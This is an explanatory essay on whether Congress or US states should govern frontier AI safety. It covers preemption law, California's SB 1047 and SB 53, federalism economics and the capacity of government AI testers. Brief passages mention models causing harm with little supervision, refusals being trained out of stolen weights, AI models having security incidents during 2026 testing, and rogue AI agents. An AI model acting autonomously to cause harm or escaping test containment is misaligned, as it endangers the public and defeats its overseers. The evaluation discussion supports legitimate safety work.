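# Federal or State Responsibility for the Safety of Frontier AI Models in the United States

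## The argument for federal responsibility and the case for state experiments

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model at the leading edge of capability, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Developers train a model with software that processes a very large body of data and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. US statutes and bills usually count a model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. These laws address catastrophic risk. A frontier model might help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or it might do great damage while acting with little human supervision.

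Congress and the state legislatures can both regulate frontier AI models, and since 2024 people have argued about which of them should. They disagree about whether testing these models takes staff, computing power and classified intelligence that only the federal government has, whether the country needs a federal safety rule, and whether Congress should stop states from having their own rules. One can accept any of these claims and reject the others. A federal laboratory could test models that states then regulate. Congress could pass a safety rule and let states go further, or it could bar state rules without replacing them. Advocates on both sides often defend one of these positions and then argue as if they had defended another.

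### How federal and state law fit together

The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers, including power over commerce among the states. Powers not on the list stay with the states, which have broad power to protect health and safety. Bona Law, a law firm, gives taxation as an example of shared authority and observes that preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same matter, comes up most often where authority is shared. The federal and state governments share authority over a model that a company trains in San Francisco and sells over the internet to customers in every state.

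When federal and state laws conflict, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives federal law priority. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes express preemption, where Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces, from implied preemption, where courts infer the displacement from a statute's structure and purpose. Implied preemption takes two main forms. Field preemption applies when Congress evidently meant to regulate a whole subject and leave no room for state law. Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both the state and federal laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. In each case, the deciding factor is what Congress intended, according to Duke University's *Understanding Federal Preemption* (2022).

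A federal floor sets a minimum but allows stricter state rules, while a federal ceiling bars the stricter rules too. Suppose Congress required developers to report serious safety incidents within fifteen days. A state could still require reports within three days under a floor, but not under a ceiling. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) counts cases where Congress intended a ceiling, even without explicitly setting one, as a kind of implied preemption. Congress can also impose a moratorium, which bans state rules for a fixed period, and it can limit any preemption with a savings clause, which lists the state laws that stay in force. If Congress has not acted, state laws normally stand. The chief exception is the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine under which courts can strike down state laws that burden interstate trade.

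Regulation tells a developer in advance what to do, and the government can penalize a failure even if nobody gets hurt. Civil liability mostly works after something goes wrong, when an injured person sues for money, but the prospect of paying damages gives a company a reason to be careful even when no official has told it how. Under California's general rule, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee set out when it analyzed the state's first frontier bill, people are liable for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". Rules of this kind make up tort law, which in the United States is largely state law. Criminal liability is harsher, since the sentence can be prison. It is also harder to establish, because the government must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt and usually has to show a guilty state of mind such as intent or recklessness. Civil penalties do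 not fit neatly into one of these categories, since they are fines that a government seeks in a civil court, often for breach of a regulation.

### California's SB 1047

The current debate over who should govern frontier models developed around SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and the state Senate passed by 32 votes to 1. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the June version, which required developers, before training began, to be able to shut the model down and to write a safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear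 weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting on its own in ways that would be a serious felony if a person did the same. Developers would certify their compliance each year to a new state regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

Large AI companies, investors and academic researchers objected, and in mid-August Wiener amended the bill. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that he dropped the perjury penalty and the new regulator and changed the legal standard. Calvin explained the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

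| | Assembly version, June 2024 | Version the legislature passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid such a risk |
| Yearly declaration | Certification to the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury | Statement to the state Attorney General, with no new crime attached |
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Existing Government Operations Agency under a nine-member board |
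| Civil penalties for unsafe development | Possible without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |

The move to "reasonable care" brought the bill close to ordinary tort law, under which courts consider what a reasonable person would have done. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), developers would still have had to hire outside auditors every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation that caused harm could have brought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the price of the computing power used in training, so the maximum penalty would have been at least $10 million for any model over the main cost threshold. The bill also accommodated federal authority by directing developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, the federal office that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation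 (CAISI), and by not applying where federal law preempted it.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 to the end, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialized models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a model is used, so a large system doing something trivial would face the same strict standards as one making critical decisions.

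Newsom's veto message does not support the claim, sometimes made, that he conceded frontier safety to Washington. He said he disagreed with those who deny California a role in matters that touch national security. "A California-only approach may well be warranted", he wrote, especially if Congress does not act, provided that it rests on evidence. He then convened a group of experts. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* presents SB 53, the narrower transparency bill the legislature passed in 2025, as putting that group's recommendations into law.

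### The case for federal responsibility

*Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (Ball and Rozenshtein, 2024), published on the legal website Lawfare while SB 1047 was still before the Assembly, was the fullest early statement of the case for federal responsibility. Dean Ball was then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, and Alan Rozenshtein teaches law at the University of Minnesota. They described the bill as making developers swear that their models were "unable" to cause $500 million in damage, but the version before the Assembly committee a day later required only reasonable assurance against an *unreasonable risk*. Most of their argument does not depend on the wording of SB 1047.

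They first asked how a state with a $60 billion budget deficit and government pay scales could hire people able to oversee some of the most complex technology ever built, and how state legislators without access to classified intelligence could weigh safety against damage to an industry of geopolitical importance. These are questions more than findings, and SB 1047 demanded less of state employees than the questions imply, since developers would have run the tests and private auditors would have checked compliance. California would still have had to update the computing thresholds, write rules for auditors and decide when to sue. If the worry about state capacity is right, it is a good reason for the federal government to do the testing, but a much weaker reason to forbid a state from making a company publish its safety plan.

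Ball and Rozenshtein are also concerned about differing state rules. Developers distribute frontier models over the internet and need as many customers as possible to recover the cost of training, so one state's rule on how to build a model affects the product everywhere. Ball and Rozenshtein compare AI models with electrical outlets and cellular equipment, which have the same technical standards across the country. They also fear that premature rules could put the United States on a wrong path permanently, because companies in capital-intensive fields commit their money years ahead. They therefore did not want Congress to wait until state laws became onerous before preempting them.

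Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told a panel in December 2026 that states might define AI products differently and that some services might leave states where compliance is too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cautions that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The bill count and the budget estimate also cover AI laws of every kind, so they are a poor guide to the burden on the few companies that train frontier models. State rules can also differ without conflicting,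 in which case a developer that meets the strictest one may satisfy them all.

Ball and Rozenshtein's most fundamental argument, in their view, is that if everyone follows the strictest state, that state decides for the country, as California did with car emissions. Most Americans have no vote in California, and its view of the right trade-off between risk and benefit may not be the nation's. Newsom cited the presence of 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California as a reason for the state to act, but Ball and Rozenshtein's reasoning implies that this concentration is a reason for the state to hold back. They grant that SB 1047 would be "a good bet" for someone already convinced that catastrophe is a substantial near-term risk, but they think the whole country should make that judgment.

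They also did not accept that Congress had failed to do its job. A bipartisan Senate group had published a roadmap in 2024 that recommended $32 billion for AI research and asked committees only to develop a framework for deciding when tests before release might be warranted. Neither major presidential candidate was campaigning for rules on models. They suggested that inaction might therefore be a deliberate choice. That is possible, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. By the same logic, Congress has also chosen, so far, to let states legislate.

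They wanted to preempt only part of "state AI law". They distinguished regulation of *models*, such as licensing or mandatory safety standards for developers, from regulation of *uses*, such as AI in policing or insurance, and of *conduct*, which applies the same law to an act whether or not AI was involved. Congress would set the rules for models, while states could keep their own policies on uses such as AI in hiring, where different approaches can coexist. They admitted that the lines blur and that even a targeted law would preempt some rules on uses and conduct. Besides limits on liability, they proposed barring state laws that hinder the distribution of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, and reserving technical standards to federal agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each state could still set standards for the software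 it buys.

Ball and Rozenshtein did not oppose federal rules on models, but their proposal would let Congress preempt state rules without first adopting federal ones. Congress could therefore adopt their full plan and leave frontier developers with no safety rules at either level, which they defended as giving the country time to debate. A reader could accept their arguments about capacity and national markets and still reject preemption without federal rules.

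### The case for leaving states free to act

The classic text in favor of state experiments is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). Oklahoma required a license to make and sell ice, and Liebmann had none. The majority held that the ice trade was essentially a private business and that a legislature could not limit entry to it to control competition. Brandeis, joined by Justice Harlan Stone, wrote that one brave state could "serve as a laboratory" if its people wanted to, testing new policies "without risk to the rest of the country", in a passage reprinted in Ballotpedia's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann* notes that the Court never overruled the decision, although later cases have effectively superseded it.

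The dissent gives states less legal support than its fame suggests. Brandeis was objecting to judges who used the Fourteenth Amendment to stop a state experiment, and his argument does not prevent Congress from preempting one. His condition that an experiment pose no risk to the rest of the country is also hard to meet here. Oklahoma's license requirement mainly affected people who bought or sold ice in Oklahoma, whereas a California rule on training could alter or delay a product that people use in Ohio. But people in Ohio also bear the risk if California leaves a dangerous model unregulated, and they have no more say in that decision than they would in the rule.

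State lawmakers mostly use the laboratory idea to argue that policymakers can learn from state laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the December 2026 panel that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. Nobody yet knows which safety duties work for frontier models, so it would help to see several in operation. California's move from SB 1047 to SB 53 is a modest example of such learning, since the state revised its approach after the first bill failed. It was not much of an experiment, however, because SB 1047 never took effect.

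Federal inaction makes the case for state action urgent. In a statement after the veto, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener complained that companies building extremely powerful technology faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" and blamed Congress's "continuing paralysis". Federal inaction is also the best reply to the worry that Californians would be choosing for everyone, because when neither Congress nor a state acts, companies that no voters chose make the trade-off between risk and benefit. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a House draft's three-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia, who signed it, has called three years "a lifetime in AI".

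A federal ceiling could also impose one mistake on the whole country. If Congress defined the models it covers by training computation, and Newsom was right that smaller models can be as dangerous, every state would have the same gap in its rules and none could correct it. Under a federal floor, one state could add the missing duty, and Congress could see whether it worked. Ball and Rozenshtein's warning about getting locked into a wrong path applies to a federal ceiling at least as much as to a state law. However, their point about California limits this argument. If companies build one product to suit the strictest state, that state's mistakes also affect the whole country, and there is no state without the rule to compare it with.

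Some advocates do not fit neatly into either camp. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption settle direct clashes between state and federal law. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep subjects such as fraud and children's safety for the states. But he also plans to reintroduce a Utah bill that would require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Presumably he thinks states may act on catastrophic risk, but only until Congress does.

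### The premises in dispute

As of early December 2026, a few states have laws on frontier developers. The main federal attempts to override state AI laws over the past year have been an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would preempt only less stringent state laws.

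The case for federal responsibility depends on evidence that states lack the capacity to oversee frontier AI safety and cannot borrow it from federal agencies or private auditors. It also requires evidence that one state's rules burden people outside the state more than they protect them. Legal authority is separate from capacity, because a level of government may be equipped to act without having the power to, or may leave its power unused. Liability raises the question of whether fifty bodies of tort and criminal law give developers workable reasons to take care or only leave them uncertain about what a court will demand. The case for state experiments depends on states trying different policies, someone measuring the results, and mistakes staying small enough to correct.

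## What the economic theory of federalism predicts

Economists have long asked which level of government should do which job, usually with parks, schools, welfare or pollution in mind. Most start from the decentralization theorem, which Wallace Oates set out in 1972. It concerns public goods, such as clean air or policing, that serve everyone in a place. The theorem says that local governments that give their residents the amount of a public good they want do better than a national government that picks one amount for everybody. It assumes that people in different places want different amounts, that each local government's choice affects only its own residents, and that a national government could not supply the good more cheaply.

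For example, a carbon monoxide limit that is worth its cost in downtown Denver may be very wasteful in Montana, according to an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. If each place sets its own limit, Denver gets cleaner air, Montana saves money, and neither suffers much from the other's choice. The theorem applies much less well to safety rules for frontier models.

### Local choice when every state uses the same model

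According to Koethenbuerger (2007), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, the theorem requires that centralization saves no money and that local decisions have no effects across borders. The argument also assumes that the national government ignores local differences. Critics have called that assumption ad hoc, because a national government could in principle set one limit for Denver and another for Montana. However, Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, note that the assumption has a good deal of empirical support.

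For frontier models, it hardly matters whether Congress can tailor its rules to different states. Developers can switch off a feature for users in one state, but a rule on how to train a model, or how to protect its weights from theft, affects the one model that everybody uses. No level of government can give one state less of that protection than another. Local choice therefore mostly loses its main benefit, which is that people who want different things can have them. That benefit remains for rules on the uses of AI, such as hiring, where Ball and Rozenshtein would also let states differ.

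The condition about cost is doubtful too. If five states each require a separate audit of the same model, the auditors will mostly repeat one another's work. The Cato Institute article similarly argues that local variations in building codes raise production costs and shelter local builders from competition. How much a national rule would save depends on whether states accept each other's paperwork, which they could agree to do without Congress.

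### Spillovers in both directions

The condition about borders fails most clearly. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024), in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century*, explain that a local government that counts only the benefits to its own residents will provide too little of a good that also helps its neighbors. They describe a two-community model in which local choice is better if these spillovers are weak and national choice is better if they are strong.

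A safety rule has spillovers of both kinds, because people outside the state share the protection and also share the cost. A state can therefore do too much as well as too little. Let B be the harm that a precaution would avoid across the whole nation, in dollars and adjusted for how likely the harm is. Let C be the national cost, including slower or dearer services as well as compliance. The state's residents receive a share s of the benefit and bear a share c of the cost. A state that looks after only its own residents adopts the precaution if

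s·B > c·C,

while the nation gains only if B > C.

The two examples below are invented. The 12 percent is roughly California's share of the US population, but none of the figures is an estimate for a real law.

| | State that hosts many developers | State that hosts few |
|---|---|---|
| Share of avoided harm (s) | 12% | 6% |
| Share of cost (c) | 50% | 2% |
| National harm avoided (B) | $5 billion | $1 billion |
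| National cost (C) | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| State's own benefit (s·B) | $0.6 billion | $60 million |
| State's own cost (c·C) | $1 billion | $40 million |
| State's decision | Declines | Adopts |
| Result for the nation | Misses a gain of $3 billion | Loses $1 billion |

Dividing both sides of the state's rule by s·C shows that the state adopts a precaution when B/C is greater than c/s. For the host state, c/s is about 4.2, so it rejects any precaution whose national benefit is less than 4.2 times its cost. For the state with few developers, c/s is one third, so it accepts precautions that cost the nation up to three times what they are worth. In this model, a state for which s and c are equal makes the same decision as the nation would, even if nearly all the effects spill over to people elsewhere.

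These two mistakes need different remedies. When a host state declines a worthwhile precaution, Congress can require it nationwide with a federal floor or pay the state to adopt it. Agrawal and colleagues discuss matching grants, in which the national government covers part of a local government's spending to get it to do more. In the invented example, a federal payment of just over $0.4 billion would bring the host state's cost below its benefit. When a state with few developers adopts a wasteful precaution, Congress would need a ceiling, because neither a floor nor a grant would stop it. A moratorium without a federal rule would stop the wasteful law but would not get the host state to adopt the worthwhile precaution it declined.

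The wasteful case also depends on developers changing the product everywhere to satisfy a small market. If they withdrew from the state instead, its residents would lose the service but still face the danger from the model's use in the other 49 states. Most of the burden would then fall on those residents, so even a selfish state would have reason to repeal the law.

Agrawal and colleagues describe two exceptions to the rule that strong spillovers call for national action. In one model, voluntary payments between communities lead to efficient decisions without a central government. Ohio could in theory pay California to regulate AI, but states have no established way to make such a bargain. In the other model, a community taxes companies that pollute, some of them leave, and the community suffers less pollution because they are farther away. That benefit offsets the usual temptation to keep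 taxes low. It would not arise with frontier AI, because a model would be about as dangerous to Californians if its developer moved to Texas.

Koethenbuerger's exception is more relevant to the present situation. If local governments would provide more of a good than the national government would, larger spillovers can make local choice more attractive, because outsiders benefit from the extra provision. As long as Congress has not set a safety rule for frontier models, people in Ohio get whatever protection California's law provides. The economic case for national action depends on the national government taking spillovers into account, and Congress may choose not to.

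### California as a test

California looks like the host state in the table, since most of the leading AI companies are there and it has strong reasons to keep them. Agrawal and colleagues report that places competing for mobile capital tend to hold down taxes for fear of losing investment. A state might hold back on safety rules for the same reason. If a developer moved to Texas, California would lose jobs and tax revenue, but the nation as a whole would lose little. On this reasoning, California should have left frontier developers alone, but it enacted SB 53 in 2025.

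The simplest explanation is that SB 53 was cheap. With the host state's shares and a benefit of $5 billion, California would accept any precaution that cost the nation less than $1.2 billion. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that the law's compliance costs are "a rounding error" for the few very rich companies it covers. He gives no figure, and he was writing against a federal bill to suspend state rules on model development. Still, a law that mainly requires companies to publish plans and report incidents should cost much less than one that delays a model's release.

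The fate of SB 1047 fits the theory only in part. The bill would have imposed heavier duties, and it did not become law. But California's legislature passed it even though the state hosts the industry, and Newsom's veto rested mainly on the bill's design. Legislators evidently considered more than the costs to local industry.

California may also bear a smaller share of the cost than the location of the companies suggests. Their customers and shareholders live across the country and abroad, so a good part of any added cost would fall outside the state. If California bore close to 12 percent of the cost, its interest would match the nation's, and there would be no reason to expect it to reject worthwhile rules.

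This one case can't confirm or refute the theory, but it does bear on Ball and Rozenshtein's fear that California would impose overly strict rules on everyone. In the arithmetic above, hosting the labs makes a state too lenient, and the states that are too strict are those with many users and very few developers. Ball and Rozenshtein could answer that Californians may be more worried about AI than other Americans. The shares s and c do not capture that difference in values, which could push California toward strictness even if its economic interest favored leniency.

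### What state experiments can find out

Spillovers weaken the case for leaving safety rules to the states, but states may be better at discovering which rules work. Economists call this idea of Justice Brandeis's "laboratory federalism," and *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (Oates 1999) lists it among the subjects of research at the time.

Several states designing rules independently are more likely than one state to produce a rule that is right. Suppose that three states each design a safety rule, that each design has a 30 percent chance of being right, and that one design's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, which leaves a 66 percent chance that at least one is right. If two of the states copy the third, the chance stays at 30 percent. Weinberg relies on this advantage when he writes that "independent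 bodies produce independent ideas".

States do not always write their laws independently. Strumpf (2002) notes in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* that ten states copied California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors. The section on the frontier AI laws covers whether those laws are copies of each other.

Even three independent designs are of limited use if nobody can tell which are good, because someone who picked one at random would still have a 30 percent chance of picking a good one. To raise that chance, states have to run the trials, choose designs that others can use, and measure the results. Economists have found problems with each step.

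One problem is that a state can learn from another state's experiment without running its own. *Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman, 1980), which Callander and Harstad credit as the first formal analysis of this problem, showed how free-riding discourages politicians who want to stay in office from trying new policies. A politician who tries a new policy takes the blame if it fails, and other states can copy it if it works.

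This example applies the model in Callander and Harstad's working paper to invented dollar figures. A trial costs a state $25 million and has a 30 percent chance of finding a rule worth $100 million to each state that uses it. A state acting alone expects a benefit of $30 million, so it goes ahead. If a similar state next door is already running its own trial, a second trial helps only if it succeeds and the neighbor's fails, which has a 21 percent chance (0.3 × 0.7) of happening. The second state then expects a benefit of $21 million for its $25 million and decides to wait, even though its trial would have been worth $42 million to the two states together, since both could use the discovery.

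States have even more reason to wait in the case of frontier AI. If developers follow California's rule everywhere, other states get its protection as well as the information, without passing a law. But the first state to act could then learn little from the others, because they may never act.

Strumpf compared local governments that free-ride in this way with a national government that values what everyone learns but must use the same policy everywhere. The national government experiments more if results in one place are a good guide to results in another, and its advantage grows with the number of local governments. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier models, because the same few developers would respond to a given rule in any state and there are fifty states.

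Strumpf also found a reason to prefer states when several new policies are available. A national government restricted to one policy at a time can test only that one. Local governments acting purely in their own interest may choose different policies, because each learns more from trying something its neighbor has not. Frontier safety offers several designs, including published plans, outside audits and liability, so this point favors the states. It would favor them less if Congress combined the designs in one statute, but it would then be hard to tell which part was working.

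Callander and Harstad (2015) identify another inefficiency in the published version of their model. States choose what to try as well as whether to try it, and a state may pick a design its neighbors will find unattractive so that they have to run their own trials. In an earlier presentation, Callander and Harstad (2012) asked whether one state's experiment is useful to all, and mentioned California's environmental standards and Alabama's school vouchers. Catastrophic risk probably divides states less than school vouchers do, since no state wants a disaster. By the logic of the model, states that want similar things have stronger reasons to free-ride.

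Callander and Harstad's remedy is a "policy tournament", in which the national government waits for the results of state trials and then makes one state's policy the rule for everyone. This gives states a reason to run good trials, because the winner keeps its own policy while the others must change theirs. The prospect of a national rule encourages trials most clearly when each has less than an even chance of success, which is likely for new safety rules. But a single rule also forces some states to give up a policy that suits them better. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), Callander says that federal guidance of this kind is "not a power grab" but part of what makes the states work as laboratories.

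The timing of preemption therefore matters. If Congress compared state laws before preempting them, and adopted the best, it would be acting roughly as the model recommends. If it banned state laws before they had been tried, it would have no results to compare. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, makes this objection to the ten-year moratorium that the Senate struck from the 2025 budget bill. He says the moratorium would have "precluded experimentation" without replacing the state rules with federal oversight.

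### Catastrophes and the missing control group

All these models assume that someone can see whether a trial succeeded. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, note that Brandeis's remark has been used in the Supreme Court to defend state choices on subjects such as medical marijuana and physician-assisted suicide. When a state changes its policy on medical marijuana, most of the effects appear among its own residents, and researchers can use people in a state that did not change its policy as a control group.

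A state's frontier safety rule leaves no unaffected group for comparison. If California requires outside audits and Texas does not, people in Los Angeles and Dallas still use the same model with the same safeguards. If the model helps someone release a pathogen, the disease can spread between states whatever their laws. Comparing disasters in the two states would therefore not show whether the audit requirement works.

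State policy experiments are often hard to interpret, even where each state has its own population to study. In the 1990s the states redesigned cash welfare, and employment among single mothers rose. Gelbach (2017), in *Uncontrolled experiments from the laboratories of democracy*, concluded that the economic boom, or some other hard-to-measure change, appears to have mattered more than the reforms. He called the resulting state programs a "crazyquilt" that does not lend itself to the research needed to learn from it. State policies to prevent AI catastrophes would be even harder to evaluate. Welfare researchers had data on a great many people and an outcome they could observe every month, while AI researchers would have only a handful of developers to study and might have no catastrophes to observe.

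Waiting for a longer record does not solve this. Suppose one rule leaves a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year and a better rule leaves 0.5 percent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90 percent under the weaker rule and 95 percent under the better one. After ten quiet years, someone who began with no idea which rule was in force would put the odds at about 51 to 49 in favor of the better one. Reaching odds of ten to one would take more than 450 quiet years. Even a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the weaker rule was in force, since it is only about twice as likely under that rule.

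This objection applies equally to a federal rule. Congress would also have no unregulated group for comparison, so it could learn little from a decade without incidents. A federal agency could vary its requirements across developers instead of states, for example by auditing some companies twice as often. But with so few companies the comparison would be weak, and the companies with stricter requirements would complain of unfair treatment.

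States can still compare outcomes that are more common than catastrophes. They can read developers' filings to see whether a duty to publish a safety plan produces specific commitments or general statements. They can count the defects that outside auditors find and check how many the developer had already disclosed. Incident reports would show whether a three-day deadline produces useful warnings or hurried reports that the developer later has to correct.

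States' reporting rules are easier to compare because everyone uses the same model. If two states define a reportable incident differently, the same developers face both definitions during the same events. When only one state hears about an attempted theft of model weights, the difference between their laws is probably the cause. Welfare researchers could rarely isolate the effect of a state's law this well. The comparison works only while developers send each state what its own law requires. If they send the longest report to every state, all the states receive the same information.

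These measures are also hard to interpret. A rise in reported incidents might mean that models have become more dangerous or that companies are reporting more honestly. A developer might file an excellent plan and not follow it. States can learn which laws produce good information and what those laws cost, but they would still need expert judgment to estimate how much that information reduces the risk of a disaster.

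Defenders of state laws also reply that any error in a single national rule applies nationwide. If Congress chose one design with a 30 percent chance of being right and barred all others, there would be a 70 percent chance that the whole country had the wrong rule. Congress could not count on experience to correct the mistake, because it might take centuries without a disaster to reveal it.

Several state rules could reduce this danger even if no one learns which of them works. If three states adopt the three independent designs and developers obey all of them, there is a 66 percent chance that at least one design is right and the public benefits from it. This arrangement works more like insurance than like a laboratory. However, developers would bear the cost of three designs instead of one. If the designs cost the same, the two extra ones are worth having when the harm a good design would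 prevent is more than about 5.6 times the cost of one design. A cheap reporting duty meant to prevent a mass-casualty attack would easily meet that condition, but a rule that held up every new model for a year might not.

The calculation also assumes that a wrong rule only wastes money. A wrong rule could also do harm, for example by making a developer publish details that help thieves steal its model's weights. If developers had to obey every state's rules, the country would suffer from every such error. Congress could get much the same insurance by writing several duties into one federal statute, and it could leave out duties that conflict. If Congress enacted only one duty, a federal floor would let states add the others. Even Weinberg, who opposes any preemption, would have Congress set a floor for catastrophic and cross-border harms and let states go further.

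## Staff, money, computing power and secrets: who can test a frontier model

Catastrophes are too rare to show which safety rules work, so governments that want earlier evidence have to examine the models. A safety evaluation is a set of experiments that measure what harm a model could do, or help someone do, and whether its safeguards would prevent it. Ball and Rozenshtein doubted that a state had the people or the classified intelligence to oversee this technology. A large state could buy some of what an evaluation needs. The federal government controls most of the rest but has so far made little use of that advantage.

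### What an evaluation takes

Evaluators need the model before its public release, while the developer can still change it or hold it back. Ideally they test it with its safeguards on, to learn what an ordinary customer could get out of it, and again with them off, to learn what it is capable of. The second test matters because someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes voluntary agreements that let CAISI test major developers' models before release, mainly for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

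The evaluators then decide what result would be alarming. A model that answers exam questions about viruses may give an attacker nothing that a textbook would not. A better experiment measures the model's contribution by choosing a step that untrained people usually get wrong and comparing how many succeed with the model and how many with a search engine. For biological weapons, evaluators have to use a stand-in, such as a harmless microbe or a written plan that experts grade, which leaves some doubt about how much the model would help with a real weapon.

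Hacking is easier to test directly. Evaluators build a cyber range, a closed network of computers that imitates a company's systems, and leave security flaws in it. They give the model a target and software for running commands, then record how far it gets. The range has to be sealed off from the outside world because a leak would be dangerous. OpenAI and Anthropic models had security incidents during testing in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

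Every attempt uses computing power, and evaluators may need many attempts. If a model has a 5 percent chance of breaking into the target on each independent try, ten tries would reveal the ability only about 40 percent of the time, and sixty tries about 95 percent. Longer attempts also let a model work through more steps. The UK AI Security Institute has warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

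The *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, gives the clearest public account of the staff and money involved. NIST asks Congress for about $16 million and 34 new positions to expand CAISI's work. The positions include five AI research scientists, five evaluation scientists, four research engineers, two specialists in offensive hacking and two physical scientists. Nearly all the technical jobs would pay either $143,913 or $169,279 a year.

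Pay and benefits would take less than a third of the new money in 2027, partly because NIST expects the positions to be empty for some of the year. Research contracts would take about $3 million. Computing power is not listed separately, but it presumably falls under equipment, utilities and outside services, which total about $5.9 million.

NIST expects CAISI to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it. Dividing the budget by the number of reports gives roughly $3 million to $4 million per report. That probably overstates the cost of an evaluation, since the budget also pays for research and any tests CAISI doesn't publish.

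Testers also need classified knowledge, which is harder to price. To judge whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work, they have to know where real weapons programs have run into trouble, and governments keep much of that secret. Intelligence about adversaries matters too, because a model is most dangerous when it supplies the one skill a hostile group lacks. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a British minister told Parliament that the UK institute works with the national security community and government experts.

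### What the American and British testers have

CAISI is small. A letter from House members (2026) put its share of NIST's 2026 appropriation at $10 million, out of $55 million for AI research and measurement and $1.85 billion for the whole agency. A discussion draft by two members of Congress, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would authorize ten times as much for CAISI. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), CAISI gets about one-eighth of what its British counterpart spends. That implies a British budget of around $80 million a year. The British staffing and testing figures in the table come from the annual report of DSIT, the British institute's parent department at the time.

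| | CAISI, fiscal 2026 | CAISI, requested for fiscal 2027 | CAISI, proposed in the House draft for fiscal 2027–2029 | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money per year | $10 million | $27 million | $100 million, plus fees | About $80 million (implied) |
| Staff | Part of the 93 positions for all NIST AI work | 34 more positions | Special hiring and pay powers | More than 100 technical staff |
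| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary, plus reports from private auditors | Agreements with the major developers |
| Output | Has stopped publishing its research | Eight published reports in 2027 | Tests, and licenses for auditors | More than 30 models tested |

The budget submission puts the 2027 request at $27 million, but *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), by NIST's budget director and a colleague, put it at $28 million in June. The $100 million is only a proposed authorization, which would allow Congress to spend that much but not require it to.

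The British figures will rise because the government promised the institute an additional £120 million in its October 2026 budget, though press accounts do not give the period the money covers. The government also announced £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

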